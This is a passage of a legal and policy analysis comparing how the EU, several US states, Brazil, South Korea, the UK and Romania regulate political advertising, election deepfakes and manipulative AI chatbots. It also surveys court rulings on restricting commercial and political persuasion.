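Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU shortly before the regulation took effect. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blames "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties". Meta contends that the regulation left it with an impossible choice between an advertising product that did not work and none at all. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, objects that the choice cannot have been impossible, since Meta made it. Meta's ban, in place since 6 October 2025, includes advertisements about social issues, but candidates can still post without paying.

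Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues reported in December 2025 that Hungarian political advertisements, including deepfakes, were still running on both companies' platforms despite the bans, often in categories such as business, finance or cars.

The best figures come from Cyprus, which elected its parliament in May 2026. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes how researchers at the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory searched the platforms' advertising libraries for the names of parties and all 753 candidates. They found at least 2,457 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, many bought through candidates' official accounts. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. TikTok has banned political advertising worldwide since 2019, but it had carried 887 advertisements on behalf of all 15 parties. The researchers found only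 one advertiser who had got past Google's ban, with 15 advertisements. Their search would have missed advertisements about issues that did not name a party or candidate.

The researchers attribute Google's better record to its checks on who the advertiser is. Meta asked buyers whether their advertisements were political but did not check whether the buyers were candidates. In the 30 hours after the researchers met Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared. Two people had each taken about a month to find the advertisements, so difficulty in detecting them does not explain why Meta had left them up.

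Liberties, a civil liberties organisation that monitored Hungary's April 2026 election, found that the bans did not reduce attempts to influence voters online. Campaigners instead turned to undeclared advertisements, pages run by proxies, and paid influencers. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) also describes systemic failures by the platforms in that election. UTS suggests, more positively, that the bans may have reduced state-backed disinformation in Hungary, but it worries that they make it harder for candidates to reach voters, especially candidates who are not good at social media.

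It is much harder to tell whether any of this affected the results. Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, takes the losing Fidesz party's 36% of the vote as a sign that the party's manipulative campaign had a significant impact. The vote share can't show that, because nobody knows what Fidesz would have won with a different campaign.

Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) makes a similar argument about Germany. Before the 2025 federal election, political actors spent about €14 million on online advertisements in three months. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. The AfD's opponents therefore lost more than the AfD did when paid advertising ended, and Who Targets Me thinks this probably helped shape the 2026 state election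 in Saxony-Anhalt. The spending figures don't measure how many votes the advertisements won. The group, which campaigns for transparent political advertising, argues that the platforms would probably have kept running political advertisements if the regulation had covered only transparency and checks on advertisers, without limits on targeting.

The bans restrict political advertisers more than commercial ones, which the regulation did not require. A lender can still buy labelled, targeted advertisements on Meta's platforms, while a political party officially cannot buy any. The party can still put a chatbot on its own website without a political advertising label. The European Commission scheduled a meeting with interested groups for 4 November 2026 to review early experience with the regulation and discuss how to make compliance easier, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application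 of the Political Advertising Regulation*.

### The AI Act's category for systems that influence votes

The AI Act has one set of rules specifically for AI in elections. Point 8(b) of Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk, meaning legal but subject to strict duties, if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Unlike the Act's ban on manipulation, this classification does not require proof of distorted behaviour or significant harm.

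Point 8(b) exempts systems whose output does not reach voters directly, such as logistics tools that plan canvassing routes or schedule volunteers. It does cover a chatbot that argues with voters. A system that drafts leaflets for staff to edit is harder to classify, because voters see the leaflet but not the unedited output.

Whether the EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends on the system's intended purpose. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk just because it can discuss politics. But a campaign that sets one up to canvass voters changes its purpose, and under Article 25 the campaign can then become the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties. The Act exempts some systems listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if they pose little risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. That exception never applies to a system that profiles people, as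 the campaign chatbot does when it infers that a voter is anxious and behind on the rent.

The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce its risks, test it, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. The organisation using it must monitor how it works and keep the logs. These duties would give a regulator the records it needs to find out whether the campaign chatbot plays on a voter's fears, and would require the provider to consider the problem before the election, but they do not forbid the practice.

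The duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July. The new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Most or all of the national elections expected in France, Spain, Italy and Poland in 2027 will therefore take place before the duties apply. The amendments also clarify the scope of the grace period for existing systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Broadly, a system on the market before the deadline has to comply only once its design changes significantly.

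Annex III has no matching category for systems intended to influence purchases. The closest entry covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so software that decides whether to grant a loan is high-risk, but a chatbot that persuades someone to apply for one is not. The Act therefore imposes stricter duties in advance on political persuasion than on commercial persuasion, although its ban on manipulation is easier to apply to commerce.

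### Federal rules in the United States

American federal election law has no general rule against lying to voters or manipulating them. The provision that comes closest to covering AI deception, 52 U.S.C. 30124, bans fraudulently misrepresenting campaign authority. It forbids candidates and their employees or agents from pretending to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also forbids anyone from pretending to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

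In 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to make a rule applying the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to deepfakes. The FEC declined in September 2024 and issued an interpretation instead. It explained that the ban already covers fraudulent misrepresentation made with AI, because the statute applies regardless of the technology used. The interpretation did not extend the ban to any new people or conduct.

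The ban could apply if a candidate's staff send out a deepfake recording of a rival quitting the race, because they are pretending to speak for the rival on something very damaging to the rival. If an independent group or a private citizen made the same recording, the first part of the ban would not apply, because it covers only candidates and people working for them. The second part would apply only if they used the recording to ask for money. Neither part covers the campaign chatbot as long as it discloses whom it works for, even if it makes up a vote to cut pensions.

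Federal law also requires political committees to state who paid for certain messages, including their public websites and any email sent in substantially similar form to more than 500 people. A committee that uses a model to write a different email to each voter may never send more than 500 that are similar enough to fall under the rule. If it changed only the names and a few details, however, it would have trouble arguing that the emails were not substantially similar.

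In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Businesses and political campaigns therefore both need a person's prior consent before using such a voice in an automated call to a mobile phone, except in emergencies. The rule protects people from unwanted calls, but it includes no test for whether the voice manipulates those who have consented.

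### State deepfake laws

States have written most of the American rules on AI in elections. Two recent counts put the number of states with such laws at 31 and 33. The totals depend on the date and on which laws are included. Wisconsin requires a label on AI-made political audio and video whether or not it deceives anyone, so a list of bans on deceptive deepfakes might leave it out. Counters must also decide whether to include laws that have not taken effect or that courts have blocked or struck down.

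Michigan's statute, passed in 2023, contains most of the elements that appear in other states' laws:

- **Depiction:** It covers AI-made images, audio or video that falsely show a person saying or doing something, if a reasonable viewer or listener would believe it.
- **Intent:** The distributor must know that the depiction is false. They must also intend to harm a candidate and to change people's votes by deceiving them, and these results must be reasonably likely.
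- **Time window:** The ban applies in the 90 days before an election.
- **Disclaimer:** It does not apply if the material carries a prescribed notice that someone has manipulated it and that the speech or conduct did not occur.
- **Remedy:** A first offence is a misdemeanour, and repeat offences can be felonies. The attorney general, the person depicted and a candidate who is harmed can ask a court to stop the distribution.

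The deepfake of the rival quitting the race fits Michigan's ban well if a campaign releases it in the last weeks before the election without a notice. The ban would not apply to the campaign chatbot, because its messages are text and do not depict anyone. This would be true even if every message were false, or if the chatbot had spent weeks finding out what frightened each voter.

Other states' laws differ in some details. Minnesota's 2023 law, for example, had no exception for labelled deepfakes when it passed. But these laws are all based on the assumption that the danger lies in a fabricated recording or picture. A court can compare a recording with what the candidate really said, but it has no such comparison for persuasive conversation. A law against persuasive conversation would also restrict far more political speech.

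If a state extended a law like Michigan's to text, the intent requirement would be another obstacle. Someone who posts a deepfake usually knows it is fake, but prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at a campaign knew about a particular false claim by its chatbot and meant it to deceive.

### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court judges election disputes and writes detailed rules for each election. It issued rules on AI in 2024 and updated them in March 2026 for that year's general election. The rules require campaigns to state clearly when they have used AI to make or alter images or sound. They also ban deepfakes that harm or favour a candidate, even if the person shown has agreed. A candidate who uses one can lose their registration or, after the election, their seat.

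The rules also allow a campaign to use a chatbot to communicate with voters if it discloses this, but the chatbot may not impersonate the candidate or any other real person. The 2026 update added a ban, running from 72 hours before voting until 24 hours afterwards, on new AI-made content that alters the image or voice of candidates. It also barred AI services from recommending candidates, even to users who ask for a recommendation. This last rule covers unpaid chatbot answers, which the EU's Political Advertising Regulation leaves out.

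Brazil's Electoral Code contains an even rarer kind of rule, a general test of manipulation. Article 242 forbids campaigns to use advertising methods intended to artificially create "mental, emotional or passionate states" in the public. Read literally, this could cover the campaign chatbot's use of a voter's anxiety about rent, but it could also cover a good deal of ordinary campaigning, since a stirring speech is meant to create an emotional state too. The provision dates from 1965, during the military dictatorship. Such a broad test is risky because whoever enforces it has to decide which of the voters' feelings are artificial.

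Brazil's consumer code also bans some manipulative advertising, including advertising that exploits fear, so the loan chatbot might break the law too. But the outright bans on deepfakes and on recommendations by AI services apply only to elections. A shop can use an actor's AI-made likeness with the actor's agreement, and a chatbot can recommend a loan, if both comply with ordinary advertising and consumer protection rules.

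Since January 2024, South Korea's Public Official Election Act has banned campaigning with realistic AI-made sound, images and video during the 90 days before a vote. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March. The ban applies even to labelled material and to videos that candidates make of themselves. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Outside the 90 days, campaigns may use such material if they label it.

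Advertisers in South Korea have no such blackout period. The country's general AI law, in force since January 2026, relies on labels for realistic AI-made content. During the election blackout, a labeled AI-made version of a celebrity can therefore promote a loan if the celebrity consents, while an AI-made version of a candidate cannot promote the candidate.

A ban like South Korea's is simple to apply because officials do not have to decide whether a video misled anyone or what its maker intended. But it also forbids harmless uses, such as a candidate's openly artificial double explaining a policy in sign language. Because the ban covers only sound and pictures, a campaign can still use a chatbot to try to persuade voters by text up to the day they vote.

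### The United Kingdom

Britain relies mainly on disclosure. Since November 2023, the Elections Act 2022 has required digital campaign material to carry an imprint with the name and address of its promoter and of anyone they published it for. The rule applies to paid political advertisements from anyone, at any time of year. For unpaid material, it applies mainly to parties, candidates, elected politicians and registered campaigners.

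A party website with a chatbot would need an imprint. It is less clear whether each reply would, because the rule covers material published to the public or a section of it, and a reply goes to one person. The imprint does not have to mention AI, targeting or what the chatbot has inferred about the voter.

Older offences cover a few kinds of content. One is making a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election, unless the speaker had reasonable grounds to believe it. Courts distinguish personal conduct from political conduct, so a false claim that a candidate had an affair could break the law, but a false claim that they voted to cut pensions probably would not.

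The 2022 Act also redefined the offence of undue influence, which includes intimidation, threats of financial loss and "undue spiritual pressure" on voters. This wording comes closer to covering manipulation than anything in the imprint rule, and a chatbot that threatened a believer with damnation for voting the wrong way might be covered. But the offence covers deception only about how an election is run, such as a false polling date. A companion chatbot that acts disappointed when its user leans towards a rival neither threatens the user nor deceives them about how the election is run.

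The government introduced a Representation of the People Bill in February 2026. It mainly concerns votes at 16, voter registration and campaign finance.

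## Court rulings on restricting commercial and political persuasion

American courts let governments ban misleading sales talk, but they have struck down general bans on campaign lies and, in California and Hawaii, laws against election deepfakes. European courts accept more control of political persuasion if the state can justify it. In both places, a government would find it easier to defend a ban on manipulation by lenders than a ban on manipulation by political campaigns.

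### How American courts treat sales talk

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids governments from abridging the freedom of speech. The Supreme Court gave ordinary advertising substantial protection only in 1976, in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy*, when it overturned a ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. In the same ruling, the Court said sellers would still get less protection than other speakers, because they know their own products and want profits too much to stop advertising just because the law regulates it.

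The Court set out its current test in *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. Judges ask four questions in turn:

1. Does the speech concern something lawful, and is it free of misleading claims? If not, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
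4. Does the restriction go further than necessary? Since 1989, the Court has required only a reasonable fit, so the government need not choose the mildest measure available.

New York lost on the fourth question, because its ban also covered advertisements for products that would not increase total energy use.

The loan chatbot's false "no fees" claim fails the first question, so the government can ban it without further justification. The line about sleeping tonight is harder to ban if it misleads nobody, because the government then has to satisfy the other three questions, and showing that the line persuades people is not enough. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records without their consent to tailor sales pitches to them. The Court held that, except in very different circumstances, "the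 fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". An American version of the EU's limits on political targeting would face the same objection. It might be more likely to survive as part of a general privacy law, since the Court disliked that Vermont had singled out marketing while letting others use the same records.

Pressure is a stronger reason for regulation than persuasiveness. In *Ohralik* (1978), a lawyer approached an 18-year-old car-crash victim in traction in hospital and got her to hire him. The Court upheld his punishment without requiring proof that he had harmed her, because someone selling in person can press for an immediate answer and leave the customer no time to compare or reflect. On the same day, in *In re Primus*, it overturned the punishment of a lawyer who had written to offer free help from the American Civil Liberties Union to a woman whose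 doctor had sterilised her. The Court treated the letter as political expression, so the state had to show actual misconduct, such as deception or undue influence, and not just the risk of it.

These two rulings are about as close as the Supreme Court has come to judging one technique in both settings. The comparison is imperfect because a letter puts less pressure on people than a visitor at their hospital bed. A chatbot falls in between, since the user can close the chat but gets an instant reply for as long as it stays open. The Court has also considered the audience. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), it refused to let Florida ban accountants from soliciting clients in person, partly because those clients were experienced business people. A tenant who is behind on the rent and using a chatbot late at night is more like the hospital patient than those clients.

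Governments can also make sellers disclose facts. The lawyer in *Zauderer* (1985) had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under the ruling, a government may require sellers to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about their terms if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. A state could therefore require the loan chatbot to mention the 4% arrangement fee whenever it discussed price.

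### Why campaign lies are harder to ban

Outside commerce, a false statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, lied at a public meeting about having won the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such claims. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine justices found the law unconstitutional. Four of them rejected any general exception for false statements. The other two applied a less strict test but still found the law too broad. Governments can still punish lies that do a recognised kind of harm, including fraud, perjury and defamation.

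If the campaign chatbot lies to obtain a donation, a prosecutor may be able to punish the lie under the exception for fraud, but will usually need some other basis for punishing the same lie told to obtain a vote. Laws that single out political speech for its content generally have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling aim and the narrowest means of achieving it.

Few laws against campaign lies have passed. Minnesota made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread false statements about a ballot question. Groups that opposed school funding measures challenged the law. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, struck it down in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014). The judges thought opponents could answer false claims themselves. They also worried that campaigners would use the law to tie up their rivals before a vote, since anyone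 could file a complaint.

Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, challenged a similar Ohio law after planning a billboard that accused Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion by voting for the Affordable Care Act. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court decided only that the group could challenge the law before being prosecuted. The case returned to the lower courts, and in 2016 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held the law unconstitutional. The law covered trivial falsehoods as well as serious ones, did not screen out frivolous complaints early, could punish companies that merely carried a message, and did not guarantee a decision before election day.

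The campaign chatbot's false claim that a rival voted to cut pensions would probably have the same protection, unless the rival could prove defamation, but a false polling date would not. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states' power to ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Officials can check a date without taking sides, and a voter who arrives on the wrong day can lose the chance to vote.

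### California's two deepfake laws

The litigation over California's deepfake laws began with one video, though the laws were a response to other deepfakes as well. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on 17 September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

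#### The law on people who post deepfakes

The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed deceptive AI-made or altered media about elections. John Mendez, a federal trial judge, blocked it provisionally in October 2024, and California did not appeal the order. In his final ruling in August 2025, Mendez (2025) held in *Kohls v. Bonta* that the law violated the right to free speech and was too vague.

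Mendez accepted that California had a compelling reason to act. Deepfakes can confuse voters or persuade them to stay at home, and states may protect voters from "confusion and undue influence". The law failed partly because it covered content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects but not flattering fakes, which made it a restriction on one viewpoint. It also set different rules for candidates, broadcasters and everyone else.

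California compared AB 2839 to the established rules on defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that defamation law deals with actual damage to a reputation, whereas AB 2839 covered content merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or suffered an injury. California argued that lies meant to manipulate people into changing their votes cause a legally recognised harm, but Mendez held that an intention to "deceive and manipulate" is not enough by itself.

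This ruling is one of the clearest judicial answers to whether manipulating a vote is itself a harm. However, it comes from a single trial judge, who was considering video and sound and had no reason to consider a conversation that wears down someone's judgement. The reasoning would still apply at least as strongly to such a conversation, because it might contain no false statement at all.

Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive in court. California could ban false speech that causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could limit the right to sue to candidates who had suffered actual harm, whereas AB 2839 let anyone who received the content sue. The state could also use fact-checking and public education, which would not restrict speech.

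Mendez relied on an expert for the challengers, who cited Community Notes and Grok on the social network X as evidence that fact-checking can work at scale. The expert may have been too optimistic about Grok, since Tsirtsis and colleagues later found that its explanations of posts were slanted on abortion. But California had the burden of proof, and Mendez found that it had offered no substantial evidence that milder measures would fail.

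The law allowed parody if it carried a disclaimer, but Mendez found that the required text could fill the whole screen and wrote that it would "kill the joke". He applied strict scrutiny to the disclaimer because it forced people to add a message to noncommercial speech. Even sellers have some protection against large notices. Mendez cited a 2019 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, objected to a label that would have covered 20% of an advertisement.

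The ruling on vagueness matters more for any general ban on manipulation. Mendez pointed out that a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please that candidate's supporters and repel others, so nobody could reliably predict whether it would harm the candidate. Even California's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law.

#### The law on platforms

The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content that users reported. Mendez struck it down in the same month, but this time because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally stops states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. That settled the matter, so Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents several of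 the challengers, acknowledges this in its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

In January 2026, California asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports X's argument that Section 230 protects every decision to publish or remove other people's posts. The other challengers also want the court to rule on free speech. If the Ninth Circuit decides the case on Section 230 alone, the ruling will do little to clarify how far states may restrict deceptive political speech. Section 230 would probably not protect a campaign's own chatbot, because the law covers information that someone else provides, and the chatbot writes its own replies.

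Feilian Huang and Yujia Liu describe both California rulings as on appeal in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang & Liu on the First AI-Saturated Election* (2026). They propose moving legal duties from speakers to distributors, but acknowledge that such duties would also carry constitutional risks.

### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive AI-made or digitally altered election media in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of "changing the voting behavior of voters". The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics, challenged the law. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), permanently barred the state from enforcing it. The ruling in *Mendez* protected only the people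 and companies that sued, but the Hawaii order contains no such limit.

Judge Shanlyn Park agreed with Mendez that protecting elections is a compelling aim. She objected mainly to the word "risk", which forced speakers to guess how their posts might affect an election and let officials apply their own values and biases. The phrase about changing voting behaviour shows why a definition based on outcomes works badly in politics. Every campaign message aims to change how people vote, whether it uses a trick or an argument.

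Hawaii's own expert undermined part of the state's case by agreeing that better media literacy would help people spot deepfakes. The expert's only reservation was that teaching it would cost more than a ban, but Park held that saving money does not justify restricting speech. The challengers also pointed to an existing Hawaii law against knowingly publishing false information about a candidate's withdrawal or how to vote. A deepfake of a rival quitting the race might therefore be illegal even without Act 191.

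*Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) calls the Act 191 ruling an important victory for satire. The state conceded that the act could cover a direct message seen by one person, and Judge Park counted this reach against it. That objection would be a bigger problem for a law on chatbots. But counterspeech, the usual alternative to regulation, works least well for private messages, because rivals and fact-checkers can answer a public video but will not see what a campaign chatbot tells one voter. A state that restricted private political chats could make this argument, which neither Judge Park nor Judge Mendez had to consider.

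Montana's law is milder than the other two because it mainly requires disclaimers. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), it applies in the 60 days before an election to AI-made advertisements that depict a candidate or party "with the intent to injure" their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". Former Republican legislator Dan Bartel and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates challenged the law before the 2026 general election. They had reason to expect enforcement. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the state's Commissioner of Political Practices had acted on complaints during the primary.

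On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled that the law was probably unconstitutional and stopped the state from enforcing it against Bartel and the committee. According to Huang and Liu, she based the ruling on viewpoint discrimination. The order is preliminary and does not protect anyone else.

Banning only fakes that hurt a candidate, as Michigan's intent requirement also tends to do, favours praise over criticism and so invites the objection of viewpoint discrimination. Legislators can make the law more even-handed by also banning flattering fakes, but this restricts more speech, which makes the law harder to defend as the narrowest means available.

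### Minnesota's law is still in force

Minnesota's law has survived so far, but no court has upheld it against a free-speech challenge. Kohls sued there too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Elon Musk's post of the Harris video without saying that it was a parody. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block the law while the case continued. Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, wrote that Franson had waited more than sixteen months to ask for an order blocking the law, although she had known about it from the start, having voted for it.

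The Eighth Circuit also decided that Kohls could not yet bring a challenge. Minnesota bans only deepfakes that a reasonable person would believe, and the judges held that the ban did not cover Kohls's video because he had labelled it. The ban might cover Franson's unlabelled copy, since the people who had found the video realistic included a governor and a US senator. In March 2026, Kohls and Franson asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

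X challenged the law in a separate case. In 2025, a judge paused X's free-speech claims to wait for the result of Kohls's appeal but let its Section 230 claim continue (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That December, the judge denied X an early ruling in its favor because the company had not shown that the law was likely to harm it (Law360, *X Corp. v. Ellison*). FindLaw explains that users who spread deepfakes might face charges, but X itself probably would not.

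If a court reaches the free-speech question, the challengers can rely on *281 Care Committee*, which binds trial judges in Minnesota. The state can reply that its deepfake law is narrower, since it covers only realistic depictions of people who have not consented, and only in set periods before a vote.

| Law | Latest main ruling | Ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, on people who post | Final trial ruling, August 2025 | Free speech and vagueness | The state cannot enforce it against the challengers |
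| California AB 2655, on platforms | Final trial ruling, August 2025 | Platform immunity | California has agreed not to enforce it against online services, but has appealed |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Final trial ruling, January 2026 | Free speech and vagueness | The state cannot enforce it |
| Montana's disclaimer law | Preliminary trial ruling, September 2026 | Free speech | The state cannot enforce it against Bartel and the committee |
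| Minnesota's deepfake law | Appeal ruling on a preliminary order, February 2026 | The challenger's delay | The law stays in force |

### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

In the deepfake cases, a person chose a finished image or video and posted it, so judges could treat AI as a tool like a camera. Judge Mendez wrote that free-speech principles "do not waver when technological changes occur". But when a campaign uses a chatbot to talk to voters, nobody at the campaign reads the replies before the voter does, and the campaign might disown some of them.

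An early ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech came in a commercial case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother sued the company behind a companion app after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims continue. Conway was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the case.

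The campaign would have a better free-speech argument than the companion company. The campaign's staff choose the candidate, the message and the chatbot's instructions, so the replies express their views even if no person wrote the individual sentences. Voters could also claim a right to hear what the chatbot says. A lender could make the same two arguments, but its sales talk would get only the weaker protection given to commercial speech.

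The simplest legal route to a common rule for commercial and political chatbots would be for courts to decide that chatbot replies are not speech. A state could then regulate both under one definition of manipulation without having to pass strict scrutiny. But judges have good reason to hesitate, because such a ruling would also let officials control what chatbots tell people about politics, including answers that voters had asked for.

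### How European courts weigh political advertising

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are clearly set out in law, pursue a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights applies it to 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. The Court gives governments considerable freedom to regulate commercial advertising but much less to restrict political debate. Unlike American courts, it mostly asks whether a restriction is proportionate, so restrictions on political speech face a weaker presumption against them than in the United States.

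The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the state in the older of its two main cases on political advertising, *VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland* (2001). An animal protection group wanted to answer the meat industry's television advertisements with one that compared pig farming to concentration camps and urged viewers to eat less meat. The broadcaster refused because Swiss law banned political advertising on television. The meat industry could therefore advertise meat, but its critics could not buy time to argue against it. The Court found a violation of Article 10 because the group was contributing to a public debate, which gave Switzerland less freedom to restrict the advertisement than if it had been purely commercial.

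In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the Court voted nine to eight to uphold a similar ban, which had blocked an animal rights group's advertisement showing a girl, then a chimpanzee, chained in an animal's cage. The majority gave weight to Parliament's careful study of the ban and its support from all the main parties. They accepted that wealthy groups might otherwise buy unequal influence over public debate, and noted that the group could still campaign through other media, including the internet. The dissenting judges saw no reason why a ban that Switzerland had failed to justify should be acceptable in Britain.

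A government that wanted to restrict campaign chatbots could follow the British approach by studying the problem first and leaving campaigners other ways to reach voters. But the majority, writing in 2013, also thought that broadcasting had an especially immediate and powerful effect that information on the internet did not match. To rely on the case now, a government would need evidence that chatbots affect people in a way comparable to broadcasting.

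The Court has also protected someone who spread a political falsehood. Before Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, a lawyer named Salov gave out a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that the president, who was seeking re-election, had died. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended prison sentence. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10, partly because Salov had not produced the forgery and had doubted the report, and partly because the punishment was severe. The judgment does not rule out milder penalties or cases against people who make such fakes.

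### The annulled vote in Romania

Romania's Constitutional Court went much further in December 2024, when it annulled a presidential election because of manipulation. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote, although most polls had placed him well behind the leaders. The Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president published declassified intelligence notes describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu. According to the notes, about 25,000 accounts became very active shortly before the vote, and one user paid about $381,000 to others who promoted him. On 6 December the Court annulled the entire election, after second-round voting had begun abroad.

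The judges found that votes had been manipulated and the candidates' equality of opportunity distorted through the opaque and unlawful use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, and through money from undeclared sources. In their view, a free vote requires that voters can get accurate information about candidates and are protected from unlawful influence. They considered the manipulation especially clear because posts promoting Georgescu lacked the labels that Romanian law required on election advertising. They also concluded that social media platforms had given him preferential treatment.

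The Court did not define manipulation, but its reasoning is closest to the idea of hidden influence, because most of the conduct it described concealed who was campaigning and who was paying. The Court said little about what AI had done, and did not identify particular false claims or estimate how many votes had changed. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about the power of AI persuasion, although people often cite it as an example.

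Critics objected mainly to the evidence, because the intelligence notes were short and had not been tested in an adversarial hearing. Later in December, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the mainstream National Liberal Party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. If so, at least part of what looked like a hidden operation for him came from a rival party. The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of the election.

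The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, published a report in January 2025 on when courts may annul elections. It said courts should identify the violations and evidence precisely and not rely solely on classified intelligence. It also warned that the effect of an online campaign on voters is especially hard to prove. The report did not judge the facts of the Romanian case.

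The Romanian judges had a serious argument for not requiring proof of changed votes. Ballots are secret, so a court that insisted on such proof might never be able to act, and this one had only days before the country would have a new president. But annulment also cancelled the votes of millions of people whom nobody had manipulated. The authorities later barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. The case shows that a court can annul an entire election because of manipulation, but the remedy is so drastic that weak evidence is particularly hard to accept.

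### What a definition would need to survive in court

In the United States, a commercial ban on manipulation could survive a First Amendment challenge if it were limited to deception and pressure that leaves vulnerable customers no fair chance to reflect. The government would also have to show that the harm was real, as the Supreme Court required in *Edenfield*. The FTC's unfairness test already includes much of this, because it requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. A definition of manipulation that covered any appeal to emotion, or any unusually effective message, would be much easier to challenge.

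The same definition would probably fail for political speech. If "likely to harm electoral prospects" is too vague, "weakening a person's ability to decide" is probably too vague as well, and a changed vote does not seem to count as the required harm. A political ban would need to specify a definite falsehood or threat and a concrete injury, such as a missed vote or a lost donation. It would also have to treat praise and criticism alike and allow only people with a real grievance to sue.

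In the United States, sponsor disclosure is the most promising rule for covering both commerce and politics. In *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine justices voted to uphold requirements that political advertisements identify their sponsors, applying a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. A law could therefore probably stop both lenders and campaigns from passing off their chatbots as independent. It would be legally riskier to make a campaign disclose, during the conversation, that its chatbot had guessed the voter was short of money, because judges might see this as forcing the campaign to undermine its own message.

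European law leaves more room for a single definition, because a court could apply the same words to both chatbots and require stronger reasons before punishing the campaign. The definition would have to be clear enough for campaigners to know in advance what it forbids, and the penalty would have to fit the offence. Courts would judge the AI Act's ban mainly under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects expression much as Article 10 does.

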